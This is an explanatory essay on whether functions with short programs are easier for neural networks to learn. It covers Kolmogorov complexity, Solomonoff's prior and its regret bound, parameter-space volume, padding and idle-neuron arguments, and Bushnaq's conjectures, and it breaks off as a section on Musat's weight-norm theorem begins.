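# Occam's razor and learning difficulty: are short programs easier to learn?

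## Short programs, neural networks and three meanings of "hard to learn"

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the facts equally well. It is named after William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity" (as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In the 1960s mathematicians made the principle exact by defining the simplest explanation as the one with the shortest computer program. A similar problem arises with neural networks, the systems behind most current machine learning, because many different rules usually fit the examples that a network trains on. But training adjusts a large set of numbers until the errors become small, rather than going through programs in order of length. Do patterns with short programs also tend to be easy for a network to learn?

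Occam's razor is of little use without a measure of simplicity, because ordinary notions of simplicity conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance (few and concise principles) from parsimony (few kinds of things) and gives Neptune as a case where the two conflict. Astronomers had to postulate an additional planet, but this let them explain the odd orbits of the other planets without complicating the laws of motion.

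How a learner should choose between hypotheses is also a different question from how it does choose. Philosophers mostly argue about whether simpler theories are more likely to be true. Machine learning researchers also ask a factual question about a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Even if program length were the ideal guide, a network's bias could be unrelated to it.

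### Measuring simplicity by program length

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program given to it as input. General-purpose programming languages such as LISP and Java serve the same purpose. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a chosen universal machine and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

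The usual definition requires programs to be self-delimiting. The machine reads its program bit by bit, with no end-marker, and must tell from the bits alone where the program stops. So no complete program can be the beginning of another. This requirement makes programs slightly longer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes one standard scheme in which a string of n bits takes about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, because the code gives the string's length before its contents. The requirement also allows program lengths to serve as the basis for probabilities, which the Solomonoff prior (a weighting of each program by 2 to the power of minus its length) needs.

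A million bits that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 can be produced by a short loop plus the number of repetitions, which takes roughly 30 bits in self-delimiting form. If the million bits come from tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that lists them. This is because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so there are too few short programs for every string to have one. Fewer than one in a million of the million-bit strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A program that lists the bits needs a million bits for the string, about 40 to mark its length, and a print instruction.

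K can be small for things that look like noise. The first million binary digits of π show no obvious pattern, yet a fixed program can compute them given little more than the number of digits to produce. A human observer or a network might well miss the rule. K also puts no limit on how long the program may run. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) stresses this point in arguing that K alone can't be the foundation for a theory of efficient learning.

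No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's K would be less than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers use compression software such as gzip. The length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor gives an upper bound on K, but a file that gzip fails to shrink may still have a short program.

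The definition mentions "a chosen universal machine", and the choice affects the answer. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that, for every object x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi's proof uses a compiler. If someone writes a Java compiler in LISP, then any Java program becomes a LISP program once the compiler goes in front of it, and the extra length is the length of the compiler, whatever the program does. The same argument in the other direction gives the other half of the bound. For long enough objects a fixed constant stops mattering, though whether it stops mattering for the patterns that real learners meet is in dispute.

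Learners usually want a rule that takes inputs to outputs. K also applies to rules, as the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. A rule with few possible inputs can be written out as a table of answers. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so any yes-or-no rule on them is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such rules.

### What a neural network searches

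A neural network is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and an offset, and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero (called ReLU). The results go to the next layer of neurons, and the last layer gives the output. A network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and a single output has about 2,000 weights, counting the offsets. Large language models have billions or more.

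Training a network means reducing its loss, a score for how wrong it is on the examples. Gradient descent, the standard method, starts from random weights and calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, and repeats. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, L the loss, ∇L its slope and η the step size. The basic method uses only the slope at the current weights, so if no small change makes much difference to the loss, it has almost no information about which way to move, even if there is a very good solution some distance away.

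A network's parameter space is the set of all possible settings of its weights. Each setting makes the network compute some function, and the parameter-function map takes each setting to its function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, write this map as M: Θ → F, where Θ is the parameter space and F is the set of functions the network can express. Training changes the weights, but the network's predictions depend only on the function those weights map to.

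Many settings produce the same function. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) gives an easy example: if you scale up the weights going into a ReLU neuron and scale down the weights coming out to match, the network behaves exactly as before. Some functions also have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of the small seven-input network above and counted how often each function came up. If all 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38) had equal shares of the settings, ten billion draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly, and the observed frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could register. Extending a curve fitted to these counts to all the functions gives an estimated range of about 39 orders of magnitude.

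A function's volume share is the fraction of parameter space where the network computes that function to a stated accuracy. This fraction is the probability that the network's randomly drawn initial weights fall in that region.

### Data, search and parameter space

"Hard to learn" can mean at least three things, and arguments about program length often slide from one to another.

*Data cost* is the number of examples a learner needs before it predicts well. *Search cost* is the computation it needs to find a good hypothesis, given enough data. Theorists have distinguished the two since the 1980s. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys a framework in which a learner must, with high probability, output a rule with a low error rate. The framework's definition bounds the number of examples and the running time separately.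 *Parameter-space cost* applies to neural networks and is minus the base-2 logarithm of a function's share of parameter-space volume, in bits.

Description length is most clearly linked to how much data a learner needs. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that when hypotheses take too many bits to specify, some wrong ones will fit the sample by luck. A rule that errs on more than 1% of cases has at most a 0.99^m chance of fitting m random examples. If a learner considers all 2^40 rules that 40 bits can specify, about 3,200 examples are enough to make it 99% certain that no such bad rule fits them all. Each further bit of description adds about 70 examples. This calculation assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits, and doesn't count the computation needed to find it.

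A combination lock shows how hard a short program can be to find. Suppose a lock has 40 two-way switches and opens for exactly one of the 2^40 settings, about 1.1 trillion. Its program is short, needing only a stored 40-bit code and a fixed line or two to compare the switches with it. A burglar who tries one setting per second will need about 17,000 years on average. But if a fault makes the lock click whenever a switch moves into its correct position, the burglar needs at most 80 moves, one to try each switch and one to put it back if it didn't click. The program for opening the lock is the same in both cases. Gradient descent works when the loss gives similar feedback, falling a little each time the weights become partly right.

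More data may not help with the silent lock. Suppose the maker prints a scrambled version of the code on the case, using a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. Barring a coincidence, that one example is enough to determine the right code. But the burglar still has to scramble one candidate after another until something matches, which takes around a trillion steps. Servedio reviews theorems of this sort, in which standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can learn certain classes of functions.

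A function's share of parameter-space volume may not track its program length either. Suppose the lock is a single neuron that takes each switch as +1 or −1 and opens when the weighted sum passes a threshold. To open on only one setting, the sign of every weight has to match the code. If the starting distribution is symmetric around zero, the signs all match with probability 2^-40, and the threshold must also fall in a narrow band, so the lock's volume share is below 2^-40. By symmetry, this share is the same for every code. With a million switches, a code that alternates up and down therefore has exactly the same volume share as a code from a million coin tosses, although their program lengths differ by nearly a million bits. This contrived case doesn't settle how volume and program length are related for the functions that people actually train networks to compute, but it does show that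 they are different quantities.

A volume share of 2^-40 is a parameter-space cost of 40 bits, which means it would take about 2^40 random draws of the weights, on average, to hit the function once. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws. The figures for real networks are much larger. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that a random draw would land near the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, and behave almost identically. They got about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits.

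That is more than the roughly one billion bits needed to store 31 million weights at 32 bits each, so simply listing the weights would be a shorter description. Part of the excess may come from the estimate, since the method tends to understate volume and covers only the region around one trained setting. Gradient descent still found those weights in an ordinary training run. A tiny volume in parameter space makes blind guessing hopeless, but it does not by itself make the search long for a method that can follow a slope.

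Views about how program length bears on these costs fall into five broad groups. The oldest, which goes back to Solomonoff, treats program length as the right measure of how plausible a hypothesis is before any data come in, so an ideal learner needs few examples to learn anything with a short program. A second group holds that weight settings play the role of programs and that simple functions fill far more of parameter space. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a related link between a function's K and the smallest weights that compute it. Researchers in singular learning theory, such as Murfet, look for simplicity in how slowly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks locally as the allowed error shrinks. Researchers who put search first reply that a short program doesn't help a learner that can't find it. Their standard example is the parity function,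 which reports whether an odd number of chosen input bits are 1. Sceptics doubt program length as a measure of simplicity because, as Musat acknowledges, on finite data one could choose a programming language to fit any other measure.

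## The case for program length: Solomonoff's universal prior

A learner needs some inductive bias to generalize beyond its examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a rule takes each number from 0 to 18 to some number in the same range, and a learner has seen it take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit those examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. So a learner that treats all rules as equally likely has no reason to prefer any value at 0. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the examples equally well and takes 0 to 9.

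A learner can't get the missing preference from past experience alone, because it needs some bias before it can generalize from that experience. If it has solved many such problems but still treats every possible next problem as equally likely, the same counting argument applies again, this time to whole problems.

Solomonoff proposed a universal prior in 1964. It includes every hypothesis that a computer could run and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970. Its best-known later defenders include Ming Li, Paul Vitányi and Marcus Hutter.

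### A mixture over all programs

In this theory, a predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 before each bit arrives. Its log loss on each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that arrived. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, about 0.15 bits if it was 90%, and about 3.3 bits if it was 10%. The probability ν(x) that the predictor gives to a whole sequence x is the product of its probabilities for the successive bits, so its total loss is the sum of the individual losses, log₂(1/ν(x)).

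Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. Their mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

The mixture's forecast for the next bit is a weighted average of its members' forecasts. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies every member's weight by the probability that the member gave to that bit, then rescales all the weights. If a member predicted a 0 with certainty and the bit is a 1, its weight becomes zero and stays there.

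In Solomonoff's mixture the list covers every program for a universal machine, and a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^-ℓ. Because the programs are self-delimiting, these weights add up to at most 1. We can also define the mixture's probability for x as the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is an endless series of coin tosses. The tosses begin with any particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^-ℓ, and if that program needs random numbers, it can use the tosses that follow. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a theorem that the two constructions yield the same class of predictors.

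Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff also described a rescaled version in which they add up to 1.

### The regret bound

Regret is the extra log loss that one predictor suffers compared with another. The central result about the mixture takes three lines:

1. No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x).
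2. Taking logarithms and changing signs, log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) + log₂(1/wᵢ).
3. If member i is a program of ℓ bits, then wᵢ = 2^-ℓ and log₂(1/wᵢ) = ℓ.

So the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most ℓ bits. The argument doesn't depend on the sequence's length or source, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the bits. The shortest program for the predictor gives the tightest bound, K bits.

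Suppose a 100-bit program prints a sequence exactly. Its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. Whenever the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. In the first million bits, the mixture therefore gives the correct bit a probability above one half at least 999,900 times.

Many sources are partly random, so even the true probabilities incur some loss. The natural measure is then how far the mixture's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that if a computable source μ generates the data, the sum of the expected squared differences over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) ln 2. This follows from the regret bound, because the squared difference at each step is at most ln 2 times the expected extra log loss. For a source with a 100-bit program, the total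 is at most 69.3. A forecast that is off by more than 10 percentage points adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the mixture makes fewer than 7,000 such forecasts on average.

Both results relate program length to the amount of data needed to learn a pattern. If a pattern has a short program, the ideal predictor can't make many mistakes before learning it. The converse also roughly holds for this predictor. Its total log loss on a sequence x is log₂(1/ξ(x)), and Ebtekar and colleagues note that this is typically only slightly less than K(x). So the predictor has a high total loss on a sequence with no short program, such as a long run of coin tosses.

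The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when errors occur. A very short program can print a million zeros and then switch to ones. By the millionth zero, the mixture will assign high probability to another, so it will be badly wrong at the switch. That error fits within the bound, but it may matter a great deal to someone who relied on the forecast.

### The version for finite samples

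A learner often gets a fixed batch of examples and must choose one rule. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, connected short descriptions with learning in this setting. The simplest form of their result assumes that the chosen rule fits every example and that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the later cases.

The calculation extends Aaronson's, which gave every rule the same length. To cover rules of different lengths, divide a small allowed failure probability δ among them, giving each rule of L bits a share of δ × 2^-L. In a self-delimiting language the shares add up to no more than δ. The chance that a rule with an error rate above ε fits all n examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, and so at most e^(-εn). Setting e^(-εn) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit rule that fits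 the data has an error rate of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.01, L ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the error rate is at most 73.9/10,000, or about 0.74%. Lowering δ to one in a million raises this limit only to 0.83%. Lengthening the rule raises it much more. A 1,000-bit rule that fits the same examples has a limit of about 7%, and beyond roughly 14,400 bits the limit exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

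A long rule can still predict well when the bound guarantees nothing about it, because the bound shows only that a short description implies low error. The bound also holds for any language the learner fixes before seeing the data, and a rule that takes 20,000 bits in one language may take 200 in another.

### Why simplicity might deserve belief

So far this might show only that short programs are convenient to bet on, but defenders of the prior want to show more. Li and Vitányi, whom Sterkenburg quotes, write that the prior "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies inferences from past to future.

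Part of the case for Solomonoff's prior is that it rules out no computable pattern. It gives short programs more weight at the start, but enough evidence can reverse that. A 1,000-bit program begins with 2^900 times less weight than a 100-bit one. If the long program predicts every bit correctly while the short one gives each bit even odds, their weights are equal after 900 bits of data, and the long program has more weight after that. A learner that considered only programs of up to 500 bits could never adopt the long program.

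Some decline in weight is also unavoidable. If the weights add up to at most 1, at most a thousand programs can each have a weight of a thousandth or more. There are infinitely many programs, so the weights must approach zero along any list of them. This shows that sufficiently long programs must get little weight, but not that the weight should halve with each extra bit or that a 50-bit program should outrank a 60-bit one.

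The main argument for the prior is its regret bound. The mixture includes every computable predictor, even those not yet invented, so none of them can beat it by more than a constant, however long the data run on. Adopting the prior therefore limits how much a learner can lose by not choosing a better method.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the mixture's reliability. The first two lines of the derivation hold for any positive weights, so a prior that gave most of its weight to an arbitrary set of long programs would also have constant regret. The mixture is reliable because it gives every computable predictor some weight, and Sterkenburg sees nothing that Occam's razor adds to this.

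Ebtekar and colleagues reply by considering how large the constants are. We need low regret against methods we could actually have used, but not against a method that happens to contain next year's sports results. Someone could plausibly find a short program by typing at random, but a learner can produce a long one only if it already has the material. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command fetches it on a computer with internet access. Their version of the prior therefore measures program length on a machine that can look up everything the learner already knows.

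With that change they prove a sharper bound. Up to a fixed constant, the mixture's regret against another predictor is at most the information that the predictor's code contains about the data beyond what the learner's stored knowledge supplies. They also prove that no short program, even a randomised one, can reliably create such information. The cubic rule in the opening example looks contrived because its formula has the observed inputs 4, 8 and 11 built in, and nobody had a reason to write it down before seeing them.

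This is a good answer to the objection that the weights have no effect, although it makes simplicity depend on what the learner already has. That background is fairly clear for a person with a laptop but not for an untrained neural network, where Ebtekar and colleagues suggest only that common computing primitives may inform it. They also accept that the mixture might predict badly. Their theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative would do much better, which is a reason to adopt the prior even if the world isn't simple.

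### What the bounds leave out

These results all count examples or add up prediction errors, and none of them limits search cost. The ideal predictor considers every program at once and runs each one with no time limit. It would therefore open the lock with the scrambled code on its case after one example, with the burglar's long search left out of the count. Ebtekar and colleagues explicitly assume unlimited time and memory, and they leave aside the trade-off between computation and data. Other researchers have built versions of the prior that penalise slow programs. Parameter-space cost doesn't come up because the theory has no neural-network weights.

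No one can run the ideal predictor, because adding up the contributions of all programs requires knowing which of them will ever print another bit, and no algorithm can decide this in general. No computable substitute can learn every computable pattern, by an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

We can approximate the probability of a whole sequence by running more programs for longer, and these estimates only rise towards the true value. But a forecast for the next bit is the ratio of two such probabilities. As Sterkenburg explains, the estimated ratio can rise or fall as the computation continues, so a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. The estimated ratios eventually converge, but we can't tell from them how close they are to the true value.

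### Training networks to imitate the ideal

Researchers have tried to build a practical version of Solomonoff's predictor by training neural networks to predict the outputs of random programs, with short programs more likely to be drawn. The lowest average log loss a network can reach on this task is that of the mixture over those programs. A large enough network with perfect training would therefore make the same predictions as the mixture, without running the programs for each prediction.

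Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language that has only seven instructions. They ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. These limits make the data computable, but they also make the target a truncated version of Solomonoff's mixture. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers (the design behind large language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time). Each run used 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences per step, or 64 million sequences in total.

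Since nobody can compute the ideal forecasts, the team also tested networks on simpler sources, where the probability of the next bit depends only on a limited number of preceding bits. A known algorithm computes the best possible mixture for these sources, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it when trained on such data.

On the random-program data, larger networks had lower regret. All the networks beat a benchmark that the team calculated from the lengths of the generating programs with redundant instructions removed. That benchmark is loose, so beating it doesn't show that the networks came close to the ideal. Transformers trained on the random programs became slightly more accurate at a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. But transformers did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on.

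Grau-Moya and colleagues also found that regret rose with the length of the program behind a sequence. But their networks had already trained on millions of sequences in which short programs were common, and a network that imitates the mixture should find the outputs of longer programs harder to predict. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, learns functions with short programs more easily. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a finite set of training sequences doesn't determine how a network behaves on new sequences. Good performance on new sequences must partly come from a bias the network had before it saw any data.

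An imitation will also never be perfect, and small imperfections can cause large errors. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, considered a predictor whose average log loss over whole sequences is within η bits of the mixture's. Averaged over sources, weighted by the prior, its extra squared error is at most η ln 2. On a single source, however, its total error can be as large as a constant times K + η2^K, and they proved that infinitely many sources reach this order. If η is 0.001 bits, η2^K is about 1 for a 10-bit source and about a million for a 30-bit source. The ideal predictor's total error on that 30-bit source would be at most 21.

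Rare sources hardly affect the training loss. Suppose only one training sequence in a billion starts with a particular string of bits. After that string, a network could make fifty-fifty forecasts for a million bits, and its average loss per sequence would rise by at most a thousandth of a bit. But if a source always produces that string and every later bit is predictable, the network gives each of the million correct bits a probability of only one half. So the data needed by a network that imitates the ideal predictor can grow exponentially with program length, while the data needed by the ideal predictor grows in proportion to it. This is a worst case, and Li and Teng show that giving a neglected family of sources a larger share of the training data tightens the guarantee for that family.

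In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let a second network, the generator, choose the training data. The generator writes programs in a similar minimal language, and a learner trains to predict the bytes they print. Both networks start from random weights. The team first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but the generator could achieve this just by adding random bytes. They instead rewarded output that would push the learner's weights along the line on which they had recently been moving. This is meant to favour patterns that the learner hasn't mastered but can build towards.

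They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech and music. It had trained on none of these, but the team used its losses on text and DNA to choose training settings. The loss fell predictably as training computation increased. The learner improved much more slowly when the team instead drew programs from a fixed prior that, like Solomonoff's, favoured short ones. Training on sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights.

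The fixed prior did badly even though it gives every program some chance of being drawn. A search through 164 million programs drawn from it for five families of number sequence found only arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. By round 256 of training, the generator had produced a program that prints powers of three. That program has six instructions and an end marker, chosen from 19 symbols, so it is about 30 bits long. By the regret bound, its pattern takes very little data to learn, yet random sampling would produce that exact program only about once in 900 million draws.

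Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, put description length into the training objective. Their objective adds the bits needed to describe a network's weights to the bits needed to encode the correct answers, given the network's predictions. The number of bits needed for the weights depends on a prior over weights. They proved that transformers have priors for which, as the transformer's resources grow, the smallest achievable total comes within a constant of the best total that any code of this kind could reach.

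The proof builds a transformer that works as an interpreter. Most of its weights simulate a Turing machine, and a set of adjustable inputs placed before the real input holds the program. Describing the whole network then takes about as many bits as describing the program. Shaw and colleagues also constructed a smoother version of the objective that gradient methods can use, and tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had set the weights by hand. The objective favoured this compact solution, which also generalised well. But standard training methods failed to find a similar solution from random weights.

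## The case that network weights stand in for programs

Shaw and colleagues had to design a transformer so that part of it could hold a program. Other researchers argue that ordinary networks need no such design, because their weight settings already behave roughly like programs. If so, functions with short programs should take up large shares of parameter space, and a learner with no initial preference among weight settings would still prefer simple functions. This might help explain why, as Ebtekar and colleagues suggest, the most advanced AI systems seem to approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

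### Padding

Solomonoff's prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^-ℓ, which looks like a preference for simplicity put in by hand. Bushnaq (2025) points out in *From SLT to AIT* that a learner can get almost the same preference without having it built in. Suppose every program has the same length and the same probability. A rule that needs fewer bits leaves more of them free, so more programs express it.

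An example in the online discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* extends a 1,000-bit program to 2,000 bits by adding code that never runs. If it takes 20 bits to mark where the unused code lies, there are 2^980 ways to fill the remaining 980 bits. A rule whose shortest program takes 2,000 bits may have only one program of that length. So if we draw 2,000-bit programs at random, the rule with the 1,000-bit program comes up about 2^980 times as often.

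If the total length of a program is fixed, a short program has more padded copies than a long one because it leaves more room for unused code. With N bits in total and g bits to mark the unused part, an ℓ-bit program has 2^(N−ℓ−g) padded copies among the 2^N possible programs. Its share is therefore 2^-(ℓ+g), which is Solomonoff's weight times a constant. One commenter objected that we can pad the longer program too, so the shorter one gains nothing. This is right if programs can be any length, but not if the total length is fixed.

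Solomonoff's own prior doesn't count simplicity twice. It gives the original 1,000-bit program a weight of 2^-1000. Each of the 2^980 padded copies has a weight of 2^-2000, so together they add 2^-1020, about a millionth of the original's weight.

The argument depends on what the language allows in the unused space. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe a language in which the argument fails. Every program must stop at its end marker, and the learner draws uniformly from a list of all valid programs up to some maximum length. Each program is on the list once, so a short program is no more likely to be drawn than a long one.

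There are also cases in between. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) relates the penalty for program length to how fast the number of possible paddings grows with their length. If padding must consist of the pairs 00 and 11, for example, there are only 2^500 ways to fill 1,000 bits, and each extra bit of program length divides a rule's share by about 1.4 instead of 2. Solomonoff's prior is the extreme case in which any padding is allowed.

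### Idle neurons

Neural networks have unused space too. If all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the neuron has no effect on the output, so the weights leading into it can take any values. Buzaglo and colleagues used this fact to prove a lower limit on a function's volume share. They assumed that each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero, and that a narrow network, with few neurons in each layer, can compute the function. A wider network can then compute it if some of its neurons have the narrow network's weights and the rest have no effect on the output.

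A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons, one output and no offsets has 101,000 weights. If each weight has 16 possible values, writing one down takes 4 bits and writing them all down takes 404,000 bits. If ten hidden neurons are enough to compute some function, the large network computes it whenever ten of its hidden neurons have the right weights (1,000 incoming and 10 outgoing) and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. These conditions fix 2,000 weights and leave 99,000 free, so the function's volume share is at least 2^-8000, which means its parameter-space cost is at most 8,000 bits.

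Buzaglo and colleagues then considered a learner that draws random networks until one fits every example. If C is the function's parameter-space cost in bits, the chosen network has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds

(C ln 2 + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

At 8,000 bits, about 56,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A standard calculation that counts all 404,000 bits of the large network gives about 2.8 million examples. So the size of the smallest adequate network can affect the number of examples needed much more than the size of the network we use. However, this learner's search might take around 2^8000 draws.

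Making neurons idle requires fixing more weights when a network has several hidden layers. For example, if two adjacent hidden layers have 1,000 neurons each but ten in each would be enough, the wide network has a million weights between those layers and the narrow one has 100. In a plain network, each of the ten working neurons in the second layer is connected to all 1,000 neurons in the first, and the 990 weights from idle neurons must be zero. Across the ten working neurons, this fixes about 10,000 weights, the geometric mean of 100 and a million.

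Many practical designs also give each neuron a scale factor. Setting it to zero cuts off all the neuron's inputs, which reduces the number of weights that must be set to about 2,100: the 100 useful weights, plus a scale factor and an offset for each of the 1,000 neurons in the second layer. As with programs, the preference for simple functions is stronger when it is easier to keep unused parts from affecting the output.

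However, needing few weights is different from having a short program. For instance, the million-switch lock has the same share of the volume whether its code is regular or random. The argument from idle neurons depends only on how many weights a function needs, not on any pattern among their values.

Buzaglo and colleagues also applied their theorem to ResNet50, a standard image classifier with an error rate of about 25% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the theorem to explain that error rate, a network with a twentieth of ResNet50's width, or about 159,000 weights, would have to classify the photographs correctly. Nobody has checked whether such a network exists, and the team warns that standard training might not find it even if it does.

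### Bushnaq's bound

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Bushnaq derives a bound without this assumption, for a learner that averages over every weight setting. It sees inputs one at a time and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. With weights w, the network assigns probability f(y|x, w) to label y on input x. The learner works like Solomonoff's mixture, but with weight settings in place of programs and a uniform prior over a large box in parameter space.

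Pick any setting w\* that predicts well, and choose a tolerance of ε bits. Consider the region of all settings whose log-probabilities are within ε of those of w\* on every possible input and label. Let V be this region's share of the box. The parameter-space cost of w\* at this tolerance is then C = log₂(1/V). The derivation adapts the one for Solomonoff's regret bound:

1. The learner's probability for a whole series of N labels is an average over the box, so it is at least the region's contribution, which is V times the average probability inside the region.
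2. Inside the region, every setting gives each label at least 2^-ε times the probability that w\* gives it. Over N labels, this factor becomes 2^-(Nε).
3. The learner's probability for the series is therefore at least V × 2^-(Nε) times that of w\*. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives the bound:

learner's total log loss ≤ C + Nε + total log loss of w\*.

Suppose that w\* has a parameter-space cost C of 10,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 bits per example. Over a million examples, the learner loses at most 10,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 11,000 bits more than w\*, or 0.011 bits per example. A smaller tolerance reduces the second term but shrinks the region, which raises C. The tolerance that gives the tightest bound gets smaller as the amount of data grows. The learning coefficient, the main quantity in singular learning theory, is closely related to how quickly C rises as the tolerance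 shrinks.

The derivation doesn't require the inputs to come from a fixed source. Bushnaq gives the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then meets animals indoors. The bound covers both kinds of picture only because the settings in the region must agree with w\* on every possible input. If they only had to agree on average over the outdoor pictures, the region would usually be larger. If we know that some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, we can leave them out and may get a lower C.

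As with Solomonoff's predictor, the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs, so most of the 11,000 bits could fall on the first indoor pictures.

The bound is also weak if C is very large. Guessing at even odds loses only 1 bit per label, so if C were 1.2 billion bits, the figure Scherlis and Belrose estimated for a small language model, the bound would guarantee nothing useful until there were more than 1.2 billion examples. And the bound doesn't refer to programs, so we need a further argument to show that a function with a short program has a low C.

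### Two conjectures about weights and programs

Bushnaq proposes two conjectures that, if true, would connect network weights to programs. Both compare a learner that averages over weights with one that averages over programs run on a universal machine with limited time and memory.

The first conjecture is that the program learner does well whenever some weight setting w\* does. The learner's loss would exceed that of w\* by at most the sum of the parameter-space cost of w\*, the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture to the machine, and some tolerance terms. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a program can simulate a network to any precision, given enough time and memory.

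The second conjecture is a bound in the other direction. The network learner's extra loss compared with any program would be at most the program's length, plus a fixed amount for building the universal machine out of weights, plus a tolerance term. Only this conjecture would show that a function with a short program is easy for a network to learn. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with weights would make hardly more difference than switching programming languages.

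Bushnaq expects the second conjecture to fail for many architectures. For the volume bound, any family of functions with adjustable parameters counts as a "network", including polynomials. A polynomial with random coefficients has little in common with a random program.

The obvious remedy is to consider only networks that can simulate a universal machine, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, and transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. Bushnaq at first thought this would be enough, but couldn't prove it for the transformers. Padding a program is easy because the machine never runs the extra bits, but a network's extra weights are still part of the calculation, and it's hard to design a network that works whatever values those weights take.

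Bushnaq's attempts kept ending with the program's length multiplied by a number greater than 1. If that number were 2, the guaranteed share for a 1,000-bit program would be 2^-2000 instead of 2^-1000. This gap would grow with the program's length, whereas a fixed constant matters less as programs get longer. It's unclear whether a cleverer construction would remove the multiplier or whether networks need some further property.

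### Musat's theorem

Musat measures how small the weights can be in a network that computes a given function, rather than how many weight settings compute it. This matters in practice because training often includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless a larger weight helps fit the data.

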